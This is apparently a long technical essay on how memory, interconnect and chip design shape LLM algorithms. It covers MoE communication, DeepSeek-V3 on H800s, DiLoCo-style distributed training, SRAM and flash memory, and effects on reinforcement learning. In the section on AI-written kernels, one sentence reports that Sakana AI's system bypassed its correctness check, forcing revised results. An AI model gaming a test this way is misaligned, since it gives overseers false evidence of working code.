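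Pipelines also leave chips idle during part of each training step. At the start, chips late in the pipeline wait for the first results to reach them. The backward pass runs through the chips in reverse order, so the early chips wait in the middle of the step for gradients to come back, and the late chips finish first and wait at the end. In DeepSeek-V3's training, these gaps took up about 2 of the 20 seconds per step. A pipeline also doesn't shorten decode for a single user, because each token still has to pass through all the chips in turn.

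### Mixture of experts needs memory and large batches

An MoE model saves arithmetic but needs more memory and communication. DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. Zhao and colleagues calculate that training it takes about 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 394 billion for a model that uses all of its 72 billion weights (a dense model) and 2,448 billion for a dense model with 405 billion. But Patel and Singh (2026) point out in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* that the chips have to keep every expert in memory, because any token may need it.

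MoE also raises the batch size needed to keep the arithmetic units busy. Because DeepSeek-V3 uses 8 of 256 experts per token, an H100 needs 32 times the usual 295 tokens:

295 × 256/8 = 9,440 tokens

In ordinary decode, that means 9,440 sequences at once. If each sequence is 4,096 tokens long, their KV caches take up 2.7 TB, even with latent attention. Together with the weights, they fill 43 H100s. Adding chips provides the memory but doesn't lower the required batch size, which depends only on the model and the chip's balance point.

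MoE is an advantage for a single user because the chip reads only the active weights, about 37 GB per token at 8 bits instead of 671 GB. Zhao and colleagues cite software that runs DeepSeek-V3 at nearly 20 tokens per second on a server costing about $10,000. Such a server needs a lot of memory, but it can be fairly slow memory.

When experts are on different chips, the tokens have to travel. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token's 7,168 numbers to the eight selected experts and to a shared expert that every token uses. The numbers take up one byte each on the way out and two on the way back, so the traffic per token and layer is:

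7,168 × 9 × (1 + 2) = about 194 KB

Over 61 layers, this adds up to 11.8 MB. The model performs about 74 billion FLOP on the token, or roughly 6,300 FLOP per byte sent. This is well above the balance point of an H100's NVLink connection (2,200 at 16 bits) but far below that of a 400-gigabit InfiniBand link, a common type of connection between servers (about 19,800). The same traffic can therefore be the main bottleneck on InfiniBand but not on NVLink.

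### Why MoE favours large scale-up domains

A scale-up domain is a group of chips joined by links much faster than the ordinary data-centre network. A standard H100 server has eight GPUs in its domain, too few for the batch of 9,440 sequences. NVIDIA's NVL72 system joins 72 GPUs at 900 GB/s in each direction.

Zhao and colleagues estimated how fast DeepSeek-V3 could decode if each GPU held one expert and processed 32 tokens at a time. The GPUs alternate between two batches, computing one while transferring data for the other. Over InfiniBand at 50 GB/s, the transfers for one batch take 121 microseconds per layer. For two batches and 61 layers, that adds up to 14.8 ms per token, so each user gets at most 67 tokens per second. At NVL72's link speed, the limit is about 1,200 tokens per second. Real systems are slower than these theoretical limits.

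*Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* found a similar gap for B200s with 128 sequences each. One exchange of tokens took 151.8 microseconds over InfiniBand at 100 GB/s and 17.65 microseconds over NVLink. With two exchanges in each of 61 layers, communication takes 18.5 ms per token over InfiniBand and 2.2 ms over NVLink.

The best domain size depends on the workload. The same study simulated 256 GPUs, either as one group or as eight groups of 32 that each held a full set of experts. With sequences of 2,048 tokens, throughput was about the same. With 16,384 tokens, the single group was faster even when its links had only a third of the bandwidth, because it stored the experts once, which left more memory for KV caches. But the small groups did better when some experts received far more tokens than others. In the single group, each GPU held just one expert, so a heavily used expert overloaded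 its GPU while other GPUs waited.

Large domains also help in training. Fully sharded data parallelism saves memory by storing a slice of the weights on each GPU, which collects the rest from the others as needed. This works poorly for MoE models because each GPU has to collect all the experts, including those that few of its tokens use. For 535 billion 16-bit weights, that is 1.07 TB per pass, which takes 1.2 seconds at 900 GB/s. If each token uses 23 billion weights, a B200 needs about 65,000 tokens to stay busy for that long. With a dense model of 23 billion weights, it would need only about 2,800 tokens to cover the shorter transfer.

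Expert parallelism moves the tokens instead of the weights. Wojdyla reports that it let Open Athena train a model with 535 billion weights, rather than 360 billion, on an NVL72 cluster, with about 23 billion active per token in either case. The run used 21.5% of the chips' peak arithmetic speed. Each expert accepted at most a fixed number of tokens, and the software dropped the 3.4% of assignments that exceeded this limit. Wojdyla compared training methods, not domain sizes, so it is unclear how much of the gain required a domain of 72 GPUs.

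### DeepSeek-V3 and the H800

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for China under US export rules. The H800's matrix units are as fast as the H100's, but its NVLink bandwidth is 200 GB/s in each direction instead of 450. Each server has eight GPUs, and each GPU has its own InfiniBand link at 50 GB/s. In practice, NVLink delivers about 160 GB/s, four times the roughly 40 GB/s that InfiniBand delivers.

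Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek describe how these links influenced the design of DeepSeek-V3, which they trained without tensor parallelism. The earlier example of two chips sharing a matrix product shows why. Its intensity is *D*/2, or 3,584 FLOP per byte at DeepSeek-V3's width of 7,168. That is enough for 16-bit arithmetic on an H100, whose NVLink balance point is 2,200, but not on an H800, whose balance point is about 4,900. With 8-bit arithmetic, the intensity is too low for both chips, and the shortfall is much larger on the H800.

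They also limited which experts a token can use. The 256 experts form eight groups of 32, one group per server, and a token's eight experts may be on at most four servers. The GPU sends the token over InfiniBand once to each of those servers, where NVLink passes it on to the right GPUs. Without the limit, eight experts chosen at random would span 5.3 servers on average, so the rule cuts InfiniBand traffic by roughly a quarter or more. As in AlexNet, the hardware layout became part of the network, because it determines which combinations of experts are possible.

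Other measures reduced the traffic or hid its delay. The team halved the traffic to the experts by sending tokens in 8 bits instead of 16, but kept the returning results in 16 bits because they needed more accuracy. The team also tested a logarithmic 8-bit format that was more accurate than ordinary 8-bit numbers. They dropped it because the GPU's units for exponentials and logarithms were so slow that converting to and from the format could add 50–100% to the communication time.

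Finally, the training software overlaps communication with computation, processing one group of tokens while another is in transit. During training, this required up to 20 of the H800's 132 processors, or about 15%, to handle communication instead of model arithmetic. For inference, the team left this work to the network cards.

The run reached 39% of the chips' 16-bit peak speed, or 44% if the count includes attention scores that the model discards. These percentages are somewhat generous, because many of the matrix products were done in 8 bits, where the chips' peak speed is twice as high. Still, slow links didn't prevent efficient training. Their effect on the design is less certain, because DeepSeek's previous model already used MoE and latent attention, and 8-bit transfers save time on any network. The rule of four servers is the clearest response to the hardware, since it depends on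 NVLink being several times faster than InfiniBand.

### Why latency matters more in decode

The time to send a message has two parts:

time = latency + message size / bandwidth

Zhao and colleagues measured latencies of 2.8 to 3.7 microseconds for very small messages over InfiniBand and 3.3 microseconds over NVLink. A message has to exceed about 185 KB over InfiniBand at 50 GB/s, or 3 MB over NVLink at 900 GB/s, before transferring the data takes longer than the latency. A single DeepSeek-V3 token takes up only 7 KB at 8 bits per value.

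In training, each GPU sends thousands of tokens at a time, so bandwidth matters most. In decode, it sends only a few and has to wait for the results before starting the next layer. This is why Ma and Patterson emphasize link latency.

Adding latency to Zhao and colleagues' theoretical limits shows that it matters more on faster links. Over InfiniBand, two exchanges per layer at 3.7 microseconds each lower the limit only from 67 to 64 tokens per second. On NVL72, latencies of 3.3 microseconds per exchange would cut it from about 1,200 to 610, so doubling the bandwidth again would help much less than before. Latency also matters more on slow links when batches are small. With one token per GPU instead of 32, the InfiniBand transfers take 3.8 microseconds per layer, less than the latency of the two exchanges.

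With large batches, bandwidth is still the bottleneck. In the example with 128 sequences per GPU, sending the data takes about 16 of the 17.65 microseconds on NVLink. Ma and Patterson's argument applies best to services that need very fast answers and so keep batches small.

Software can remove some of the delay. DeepSeek lets the GPU start network transfers without going through the server's main processor. Ma and Patterson suggest networks with fewer hops between chips, even if this gives up some bandwidth, and switches that add up partial results on the way. A chip could also write small incoming messages straight to on-chip memory. They also suggest that if a message is late, the chip could continue with an earlier result, provided the answers remain good enough.

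### Training with fewer exchanges

Links between data centres are slower still, and developers increasingly need them. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that the largest clusters are outgrowing single sites. Suppose two sites each train a copy of DeepSeek-V3 and exchange 16-bit gradients after every 20-second step. Each site would have to send 1.3 TB to the other per step, which needs a link of about 540 gigabits per second.

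DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, reduces this traffic by letting the sites train separately for many steps. It developed from federated learning, which trains a shared model on data that stay on people's own devices. One round works as follows:

1. All *M* sites start with the same weights, *θ*.
2. Each site trains on its own text for *H* steps and arrives at different weights, *θ*ₘ.
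3. The sites exchange their changes and average them: Δ = (1/*M*) Σₘ (*θ* − *θ*ₘ).
4. A second optimiser uses Δ as if it were a gradient to update *θ*, and every site continues from the result.

If a weight starts at 1.00 and two sites change it to 0.90 and 0.96, then Δ, the average decrease, is 0.07. Subtracting Δ from 1.00 gives the average of the two sites' weights, 0.93. DiLoCo also adds momentum, which carries part of the earlier changes forward and produces much better models than simple averaging.

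The sites communicate once every *H* steps, so total traffic falls by a factor of *H*. With *H* = 24, the two sites in the example would need an average of 22 gigabits per second. But they would still send everything at once, so they would briefly need a fast link. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the weights into fragments, exchanges them at different steps, and continues training while a fragment is in transit.

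Fewer exchanges can harm the model because its copies drift apart between exchanges. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes this as the tradeoff for communicating less, but it also cites evidence that DiLoCo can match ordinary training at the same compute budget.

The best controlled test is Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), which compared the same models trained with ordinary data parallelism and with eight separate groups of chips that exchanged each fragment of the model every 24 steps. The table shows average benchmark scores for runs without hardware failures.

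| Model | Text, ordinary | Text, DiLoCo | Vision, ordinary | Vision, DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion weights, dense | 70.1 | 69.8 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| 2.8 billion active weights, MoE | 68.4 | 67.9 | 54.9 | 55.1 |

The differences are small and go in both directions. The method also matched ordinary training in a dense model with 9 billion weights, the largest in the comparison. Larger models may behave differently, although DiLoCo did better relative to ordinary training as models grew.

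In this version the groups also don't wait for one another. A central program on ordinary processors collects fragments from whichever groups are ready, and gives more weight to groups that have processed more text. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year, one chip failed about every 26 seconds. The chips spent 88% of their time on useful training, compared with 58% for ordinary training that continues on the remaining chips after a failure. Low-communication training may therefore be worthwhile even where links are fast.

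### The largest runs over the internet

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a Decoupled DiLoCo run that trained a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions, over links of 2–5 gigabits per second. The run needed 236 times less bandwidth than ordinary training. Other groups have trained larger models over ordinary internet connections. In the table, training FLOP are six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, and the score is the average of seven benchmarks.

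| Run | Weights | Tokens | Training FLOP | How it reduces traffic | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | exchange every 100 steps, in 8 bits | 57.7 |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | compressed exchange every step | 49.0 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | compressed exchange every 30 steps | 69.6 |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | compact transfers between pipeline stages | not given |

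The largest is Covenant-72B (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026). Anyone could join, and up to 20 participants took part at a time, each with at least eight B200s. For every 4,096 weights, a participant sends only the 64 largest changes, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This takes 0.22 bits per weight instead of 32, a 146-fold reduction. The participant keeps what it didn't send and adds most of it to the next round's changes.

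Lidin and colleagues report that each round had 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. Their reported download speed of 500 megabits per second doesn't fit their other figures. Updates from 19 other participants amount to about 37 GB, which would take ten minutes to download at that speed. Downloading them in 70 seconds takes about 4 gigabits per second, so the reported speed may be for each of the eight GPUs. The method still needs far less bandwidth than ordinary training, but a household connection would not be enough.

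Covenant-72B scores close to two models of similar size trained in ordinary data centres, K2 (69.3) and LLaMA-2-70B (71.3), which used somewhat more training compute. The models were also trained on different data, so the comparison is of little use for judging how much the method itself reduces quality. Covenant-72B's training run was small by the standards of leading developers, using about a thirteenth of the compute that Patel and Singh estimate for Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024.

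DiLoCo reduces only the traffic between copies of the model. Each participant still needs fast links between its own chips and enough memory for a whole copy. At 16 bytes per weight, a 72-billion-weight model takes up 1.15 TB, most of the memory of eight B200s.

Pluralis Research avoided this requirement by running a pipeline over the internet, with each participant holding only some of the layers. *Agora* (2026) reports that 330 participants, mostly with consumer GPUs, trained Pluralis-8B in 40 days. The model came close to a reference run in a data centre, but the system processed only 63% as many tokens per unit of available computing power as centralised H100s, so training took about 1.6 times as much computing capacity.

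## Which algorithms would coming hardware favour?

Engineers can use the roofline model to estimate which algorithms would run well on chips that don't exist yet. These forecasts are less reliable than calculations for existing chips, because models, software and demand change before the new chips arrive.

### A forecasting procedure

A forecast takes four steps:

1. Project the hardware: arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the speed of links. Project the size of models and the length of texts as well.
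2. For each candidate algorithm, count the FLOP, the bytes read, the bytes sent to other chips and the bytes stored.
3. Check that the data fit in memory, then estimate the time per step as max(FLOP / peak FLOP/s, bytes read / memory bandwidth, latency + bytes sent / link bandwidth). Correct for quality. If an algorithm is three times as fast but needs twice as large a model to match its rival, its real advantage is about 1.5 times.
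4. Allow for the time it takes to design chips, write software and train models.

In the early 1980s, this procedure would have worked well for linear algebra. Caches were spreading, LINPACK had very low arithmetic intensity, and Hong and Kung had just published their bound on data traffic. Blocked programs needed no correction for quality. The forecaster would have picked the right algorithm but might not have expected LAPACK to take until 1992.

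In 2016, Google's engineers knew that LSTMs ran far below the first TPU's peak speed and had to wait for the previous token even in training. They could have predicted that a language model without this wait would win as training runs grew, but not which one. Convolutional networks for text also avoided the wait, and the evidence that transformers learn more from the same number of FLOP came years later. Forecasters can't complete step 3 for a design until someone has trained it at scale.

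By the end of 2019, Shazeer had tested shared keys and values, and the arithmetic intensity of standard attention during decoding was far below the V100's balance point. The obvious forecast was that attention heads would come to share keys and values, and it was correct. In Patel and Singh's interpretation, hardware drove the whole sequence from multi-head to latent attention. But grouped-query attention didn't appear until 2023, and the calculation gave no reason to expect latent attention specifically.

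These cases flatter the procedure, because it is easy to choose good examples in hindsight. Two well-known bets on hardware turned out worse.

### Two bets that failed

Groq and Cerebras, both founded about a decade ago, designed chips that kept all their data in SRAM, the fast memory on the processor die. Cerebras even made each chip from an entire silicon wafer. Both companies were right that bandwidth would be scarce, but Ma and Patterson note that language models soon outgrew the SRAM and both had to add external DRAM. A forecaster who projected the hardware but not model size would have made the same mistake.

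The other approach was processing in memory, which puts small processors on the memory dies, next to the banks that hold the data. It offers 5 to 10 times the usual bandwidth per watt. But each processor works on a bank of only 32–64 MB, so a 70 GB model has to be cut into more than 1,000 pieces that rarely need to communicate. Processors made with a DRAM process are also slower and take up space that could store data. Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, say in their experience the method is too hard to program for language models in data centres. They think it is more plausible for phones, which run smaller models for one user.

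Patel and Singh disagree, calling processing in memory, used alongside other chips, the most promising near-term response to the memory wall. Neither paper tests the question on a commercial service, but Ma and Patterson's objection is more specific, and extra bandwidth per watt doesn't resolve it.

### SRAM chips return for decode

Demand for fast decode has since revived both SRAM designs. NVIDIA obtained Groq's chip in a $20 billion deal in December 2025. NVIDIA (2026) announced in August that Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 such chips, was in full production. The cloud company Nebius was the first to adopt the rack, and Groq, which continues as a cloud provider, also plans to use it.

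Each chip has 500 MB of SRAM and reads it at 150 TB/s, nearly eight times Rubin's memory bandwidth. The whole rack holds 128 GB and performs 315,000 trillion FLOP/s at 8 bits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Its balance point is about 8 FLOP per byte, compared with 591 for an H100 at 8 bits, so in principle processing four tokens per read of the weights is enough to keep the arithmetic units busy.

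The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 3,431 tokens per second on a private NVIDIA system running Gemma 4 31B, a dense model with 31 billion weights, after prompts of 100,000 tokens. The fastest public service reached 870 tokens per second. This comparison favours NVIDIA because its system handled one request at a time, while customers shared the public services.

Memory bandwidth no longer limits this speed. At 8 bits per weight, the rack could read the whole model in less than a microsecond, but each token took about 290 microseconds. The speed was almost the same with prompts of 10,000 tokens, so reading the KV cache is probably not the bottleneck either. Much of the time may go to passing small results between chips. Each hop takes 0.35 microseconds, and every layer needs several exchanges.

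To limit this delay, NVIDIA's compiler plans every transfer in advance, down to the clock cycle, so chips don't have to request data or compete for a link. The chips send each 320-byte piece of a result as soon as it is ready.

SRAM's weakness is still its small capacity. DeepSeek-V3's weights would fill more than 1,300 of these chips, or over five racks, before counting any KV cache. The new rack supplements its SRAM with 12 TB of ordinary DDR5 memory, according to *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX*, an online reference page.

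Cerebras has found large customers too. Cerebras (2026) reported a contract with OpenAI for 750 megawatts of computing capacity, worth more than $20 billion. *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that it also signed a deal with Microsoft in November. Its cloud revenue rose 265% in a year to $142 million in the third quarter, while hardware sales fell from $97 million to $69 million (24/7 Wall St., *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026*, 2026). The company still made a loss. Patel and Singh estimate that GPUs account for roughly 80% of AI chip revenue, so SRAM chips remain a specialised product for customers who will pay for speed.

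### High-bandwidth flash

High-bandwidth flash has the opposite strengths to SRAM. It stacks dies of flash, the memory used in solid-state drives, the way HBM stacks DRAM. Ma and Patterson estimate that one stack could hold 512 GB, compared with 48 GB for an HBM4 stack, and that both could deliver 1,638 GB/s.

Dividing capacity by bandwidth gives the time to read the whole memory once. The last column shows how much of its memory a chip could read in 50 ms, the time per token at 20 tokens per second. The SRAM figures are for one Groq 3 chip, and the others come from Ma and Patterson.

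| Memory | Capacity | Bandwidth | Time for a full read | Share readable in 50 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM, one chip | 0.5 GB | 150,000 GB/s | 3.3 microseconds | all |
| HBM4, one stack | 48 GB | 1,638 GB/s | 29 ms | all |
| High-bandwidth flash, one stack | 512 GB | 1,638 GB/s | 313 ms | 16% |
| DDR5, one module | 64 GB | 51 GB/s | 1.3 seconds | 4% |
| Ordinary flash card | 4,096 GB | 4 GB/s | 17 minutes | 0.005% |

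Flash therefore suits models that read a small part of their weights for each token. DeepSeek-V3's 671 GB of 8-bit weights would fit in two flash stacks but would need 14 HBM4 stacks. For a single user, the chip reads only the 37 GB of active weights per token, which takes 11 ms from flash and 1.6 ms from HBM4. A dense model of the same size would take 205 ms per token from flash, too slow for a 50 ms target.

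This advantage shrinks when many users share the chip, because their tokens select different experts. If the selections are independent, 64 tokens would use about 87% of DeepSeek-V3's experts, and each step would take about 180 ms. Flash works best with small batches, or with tokens that tend to use the same experts.

Flash also has to be read in whole pages of about 4 KB, each read takes microseconds to start, and repeated writing wears it out. Ma and Patterson conclude that flash can store weights and slowly changing text collections, but not a KV cache that grows with every token.

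Oliveira, Tavakkol and colleagues (2026), in *FLINT*, likewise use flash only for weights. In their simulations, a system with flash reached 50 ms per token with about a third as many GPUs as one with HBM alone. Most of the researchers work at Huawei. The paper focuses on small systems with small batches, where flash helps most.

Each read from flash slightly disturbs neighbouring cells, so the controller has to rewrite a block after roughly 100,000 to a million reads. A block contains about 1,000 pages, so if a stack read its entire contents continuously, every block would need rewriting after half a minute to five minutes. FLINT adds a spare section of flash where the controller can write the new copy while the other sections continue to serve reads. A model that reads few of its weights per token would need this rewriting less often.

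Two other groups think flash can hold the KV cache after all. Jonnalagadda and colleagues point out that decode adds entries to the cache but never changes old ones, and that all of a request's entries can be deleted together. Yu, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing High Bandwidth Flash for LLM Serving*, simulated how long the flash would last before writes wore it out. It lasted 0.99 years when requests were served in order of arrival. Prioritising requests whose earlier text was still cached, and leaving 10% of the memory free, extended this to 13.63 years. The estimate assumes that each cell survives 100,000 writes.

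In the same simulations, adding flash cut the time to finish a set of agent conversations by 21–87% compared with the best HBM-only system. The gain came mostly from keeping old conversations in memory instead of reloading or recomputing them. But individual users sometimes waited longer. In the test with the largest gain, the average time per token rose from 151 to 217 ms.

Where the flash sits also matters. A dense model with 32 billion weights took 6% longer than with HBM alone when flash replaced half of the HBM stacks beside the processor. It finished sooner only when the flash sat behind the HBM stacks and took none of their space.

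### An attention method designed for flash

SPLASH, a sparse attention method from Jonnalagadda and colleagues, is already designed for this memory. Their simulated GPU has 3 TB of flash with a bandwidth of 8 TB/s, so it can read only about a quarter of the flash in 100 ms. With full attention, serving 64 users with a million tokens each on a 235-billion-weight Qwen model would take 17 GPUs, most of them added for their bandwidth. Reading only 5% of the cache reduces the number of GPUs to five.

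Ordinary sparse attention would lose much of this saving. A 4 KB page holds 16 keys, so fetching one selected key may also fetch 15 unwanted ones. SPLASH makes three changes:

- The flash stack keeps a short summary of each page of keys and compares the summaries with the query, which means scanning 16 times less data.
- Before writing tokens to flash, it groups those that the same queries tend to select, so that fewer pages are needed.
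- It spreads the selected pages across the more than 1,000 sections of a stack that can be read in parallel.

These changes and the design of the memory system together raised throughput by up to 4.5 times over the strongest alternative. If flash becomes common, attention that selects whole pages should therefore become more competitive with methods that select individual tokens, such as DeepSeek's indexer. Recurrent layers would be somewhat less appealing, because the memory capacity they save would be cheaper.

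All these results come from simulations. SanDisk, which first proposed the technology, said in 2025 that it aimed to deliver samples in the second half of 2026 and expected the first AI devices to use them in early 2027. SK Hynix has joined the development.

### HBM successors and stacked processors

HBM4 increases both memory bandwidth and capacity, but NVIDIA has increased arithmetic throughput along with it. If that continues, today's memory-saving algorithms should keep their advantage, and the need for large batches may even grow. At 4 bits, Rubin needs 456 tokens per read of the weights to keep its arithmetic units busy. An MoE model that uses 8 of 256 experts per token would therefore need about 14,600 sequences at once, up from 9,440 on an H100.

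Memory makers have said little about dates for later versions of HBM. At Hot Chips in August 2026, Samsung presented custom base dies (the bottom layer of a stack) and a future design called zHBM, while SK Hynix described 3D-stacked chips as the future. Micron gave no outlook for HBM4E or HBM5. In *HBM der Zukunft*, Rißka (2026) expects stacking, energy use and cooling to become as important as bandwidth.

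Ma and Patterson prefer processing near memory, which puts processors on separate dies close to the memory. Each processor could then work on 16–32 GB instead of a single small memory bank, which would make dividing a model much easier. They expect 2 to 5 times the usual bandwidth per watt.

One version builds the processor into the base die of an HBM stack. This keeps the same bandwidth but uses a third to a half of the power, because the data travel a shorter distance. A more ambitious version stacks memory and processor with many more vertical connections, which also raises bandwidth. This stack is hard to cool, so the processor may have to run more slowly. Ma and Patterson consider a slower processor acceptable for decode, which needs little arithmetic.

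But several of the newest algorithms depend on spare arithmetic capacity. Suppose an H100 had four times its memory bandwidth and the same arithmetic speed, which would lower its 16-bit balance point from 295 to 74. Grouped-query attention with eight heads per group would then take 0.6 nanoseconds per cached token and layer instead of 2.4. Latent attention would improve only from 0.34 nanoseconds to 0.28, because it would become compute-bound. It would then be about twice as fast as grouped-query attention, down from seven times as fast. If arithmetic speed were also halved to limit heat, the two would be about equally fast.

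Speculative decoding would become less useful for the same reason. In the earlier 70-billion-weight example, drafting four tokens stops helping at about 198 sequences. With four times the bandwidth, it would stop helping at about 50. Text diffusion and Mamba-3's MIMO update would also lose some of their advantage, while ordinary recurrent layers and simpler forms of attention would benefit.

### Faster links and separate chips for prefill and decode

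Links with lower latency would mainly help models that many chips run together for a few users. With a latency of 3.3 microseconds per exchange, the theoretical limit for DeepSeek-V3 on NVIDIA's 72-GPU system was about 610 tokens per second. At LPX's 0.35 microseconds, it would be about 1,100, assuming one hop per exchange. Lower latency would favour tensor parallelism and MoE in decode but do little for training.

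Companies are also starting to run prefill and decode on different kinds of chip. Amazon (2026) announced a service that uses its own Trainium chips for prefill and Cerebras's wafers for decode. NVIDIA offers three ways to combine its LPX racks with Rubin GPUs:

- The GPUs run prefill and pass the KV cache to LPX, which runs decode.
- The GPUs compute attention and hold the cache, while LPX runs the other large layers.
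- LPX runs a small draft model, and the GPUs check its guesses.

The first arrangement favours models with small caches, because the cache has to cross a network. For a prompt of 100,000 tokens, LLaMA-3.1 405B's cache would take about a second to send at 50 GB/s, DeepSeek-V3's would take 140 ms, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's would take about 2 ms. The third arrangement needs almost no transfer, so it could pair SRAM chips with models far too large to fit in them.

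Cerebras expects running prefill and decode on separate chips to provide five times as much capacity for fast decode, because its chips no longer spend time on prefill. But a fixed number of each chip suits only one ratio of prefill to decode work. IEEE ComSoc's *AWS to deploy AI inference chips from Cerebras in its data centers* describes the split as ideal for large, stable workloads, while customers with a changing mix are usually better off running both phases on the same system.

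### Algorithms can change before the chip arrives

Chip designers have to design for algorithms that already exist. *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a ten-year research agenda from universities and chip companies, warns that "tomorrow's chips are optimized for today's workloads", since AI changes within months and hardware over years. As with the hardware lottery, this can strengthen algorithms that are already popular, but it can also leave a new chip with fewer workloads that suit it.

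High-bandwidth flash could face this problem. SPLASH's example of 64 users with a million tokens each assumes a model with grouped-query attention. With the cache design of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the same 64 million tokens would take up 57 GB, which fits in the HBM of a single Rubin GPU. Storing the weights of large MoE models is therefore a safer use for flash than storing the cache.

Product plans can change quickly too. NVIDIA had planned a chip specifically for prefill, the Rubin CPX, but dropped it from its roadmap after the Groq deal, according to Tom's Hardware.

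### AI-written kernels

AI systems may shorten the lead time for software. Experts can take weeks or months to write a good kernel, a low-level program that performs one operation on a chip. Chen and colleagues propose using AI to generate code and help design chips, but they don't measure how much time it saves.

In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly rewrites a program with language models and keeps the best versions, made an important matrix kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. It also made a FlashAttention kernel up to 32.5% faster. On KernelBench, a test with 250 tasks, the best models of early 2025 matched standard PyTorch in less than 20% of cases. Models have improved greatly since then, so these figures probably understate what they can do now.

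Kernels suit this kind of automated search because a program can compare each new version with a slow but correct one and time both. But the tests have to be thorough. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI had to revise its results after its system bypassed the correctness check.

AlphaEvolve's gains were in common operations on Google's existing chips. Writing the first kernel for an unusual algorithm or chip could matter more, since missing software was the most common cause of failure when Mince and colleagues moved functions between GPUs and TPUs. Better kernels bring more algorithms close to the hardware's limit, which should make roofline forecasts more accurate, though they can't change a chip's balance point.

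### Conditional forecasts

Each forecast in the table is for a case where one type of hardware becomes common while the others change little. The forecasts for SRAM chips and for separate prefill and decode chips are the most certain, because companies already sell such systems. The forecasts for flash are based on simulations, and those for stacked processors are based on simple calculations.

| If this becomes common | Limit it relieves | Expected | Algorithms that gain | Algorithms that lose |
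|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4 and successors, with arithmetic growing as fast | bandwidth and capacity | HBM4 in 2026, later versions undated | few changes: latent and sparse attention and low-precision weights keep their advantage | MoE in services with few users, if 4-bit arithmetic grows faster |
| High-bandwidth flash | capacity | first devices in 2027 at the earliest | MoE with few active weights, attention that selects whole pages | large dense models, recurrent layers used to save capacity |
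| Processors near or under the memory | bandwidth | no firm dates | grouped-query attention, ordinary recurrent layers | latent attention, speculative decoding, text diffusion |
| SRAM chips for decode | bandwidth | in production | small dense models, draft models, long reasoning for one user | very large models that have to fit entirely in SRAM |
| Low-latency links | link latency | in LPX racks now, no date for GPUs | tensor parallelism and MoE with small batches | methods that accept extra arithmetic to avoid communication |
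| Separate prefill and decode chips | mismatch between the two phases | in use or announced in 2026 | attention with a small KV cache, speculative decoding with a separate draft model | attention with a large KV cache |

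## What do hardware trends imply for the pace of AI capabilities?

A hardware change makes AI more capable only if developers can use it to build or run better models. They can do this in four ways, which depend on different parts of the hardware.

| Route | What developers gain | Usual bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency | a better model from the same chips | arithmetic, sometimes links |
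| Affordable model size | more weights at the same price per token | memory capacity and links |
| Reasoning and agent work per dollar | more tokens spent on each task | memory bandwidth |
| Speed of reinforcement learning | more practice attempts per day | memory for the attempts, arithmetic for learning from them |

Training has the least left to gain from better data movement. DeepSeek-V3's training run reached 39% of the hardware's peak speed, so perfect software could have made it at most about 2.5 times as fast in the same number format.

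The other routes have more room to grow. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up about 1.6 TB at 4.5 bits each, which would fill most of the memory in three H100 servers. A rack of 72 B300s has 20.7 TB and could hold them with more than 90% of its memory free. For reasoning, the algorithm can matter more than the chip. If a model with DeepSeek-V3's cache writes 100,000 tokens while working with a million-token text, an H100 spends 35 minutes just reading the cache, compared with less than half a minute for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's cache.

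### Reinforcement learning

Pretraining teaches a model to predict text. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model then attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts is ordinary decoding, so it is usually memory-bound, while learning from them is compute-bound.

Suppose the earlier model with 70 billion 8-bit weights writes answers of 7,500 tokens. One H100 can hold the weights and the KV caches of only eight full-length answers. Each generation step reads about 80 GB and produces eight tokens, so generation takes 3.0 ms per token. Training on a token takes 1.1 ms at 40% of the chip's 16-bit peak. Generation takes 74% of the combined time, although it needs only a quarter of the FLOP.

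The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but larger and faster memory. It could hold 58 answers and generate a token in 0.5 ms, making the whole process 2.6 times as fast. Doubling the H100's arithmetic speed would make the process only 1.15 times as fast. Software can achieve a similar gain to the H200's without new chips. If eight H100s share one copy of the weights, the freed memory cuts generation to about 0.4 ms of chip time per token, provided the links between the chips keep up. This supports the argument in *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a LessWrong forum discussion, that 72-GPU systems help RL more than pretraining.

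Long attempts also cause a delay that extra chips can't remove. At 48 tokens per second, a 100,000-token attempt takes 35 minutes, so 1,000 rounds in sequence would take 24 days. Developers can start a new round before the slowest attempts finish, but the model then trains partly on answers from an older version of itself.

RL can raise capability without any improvement in pretraining. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 149, while GPT-4.5, which had a lower pretraining loss, scored 137.

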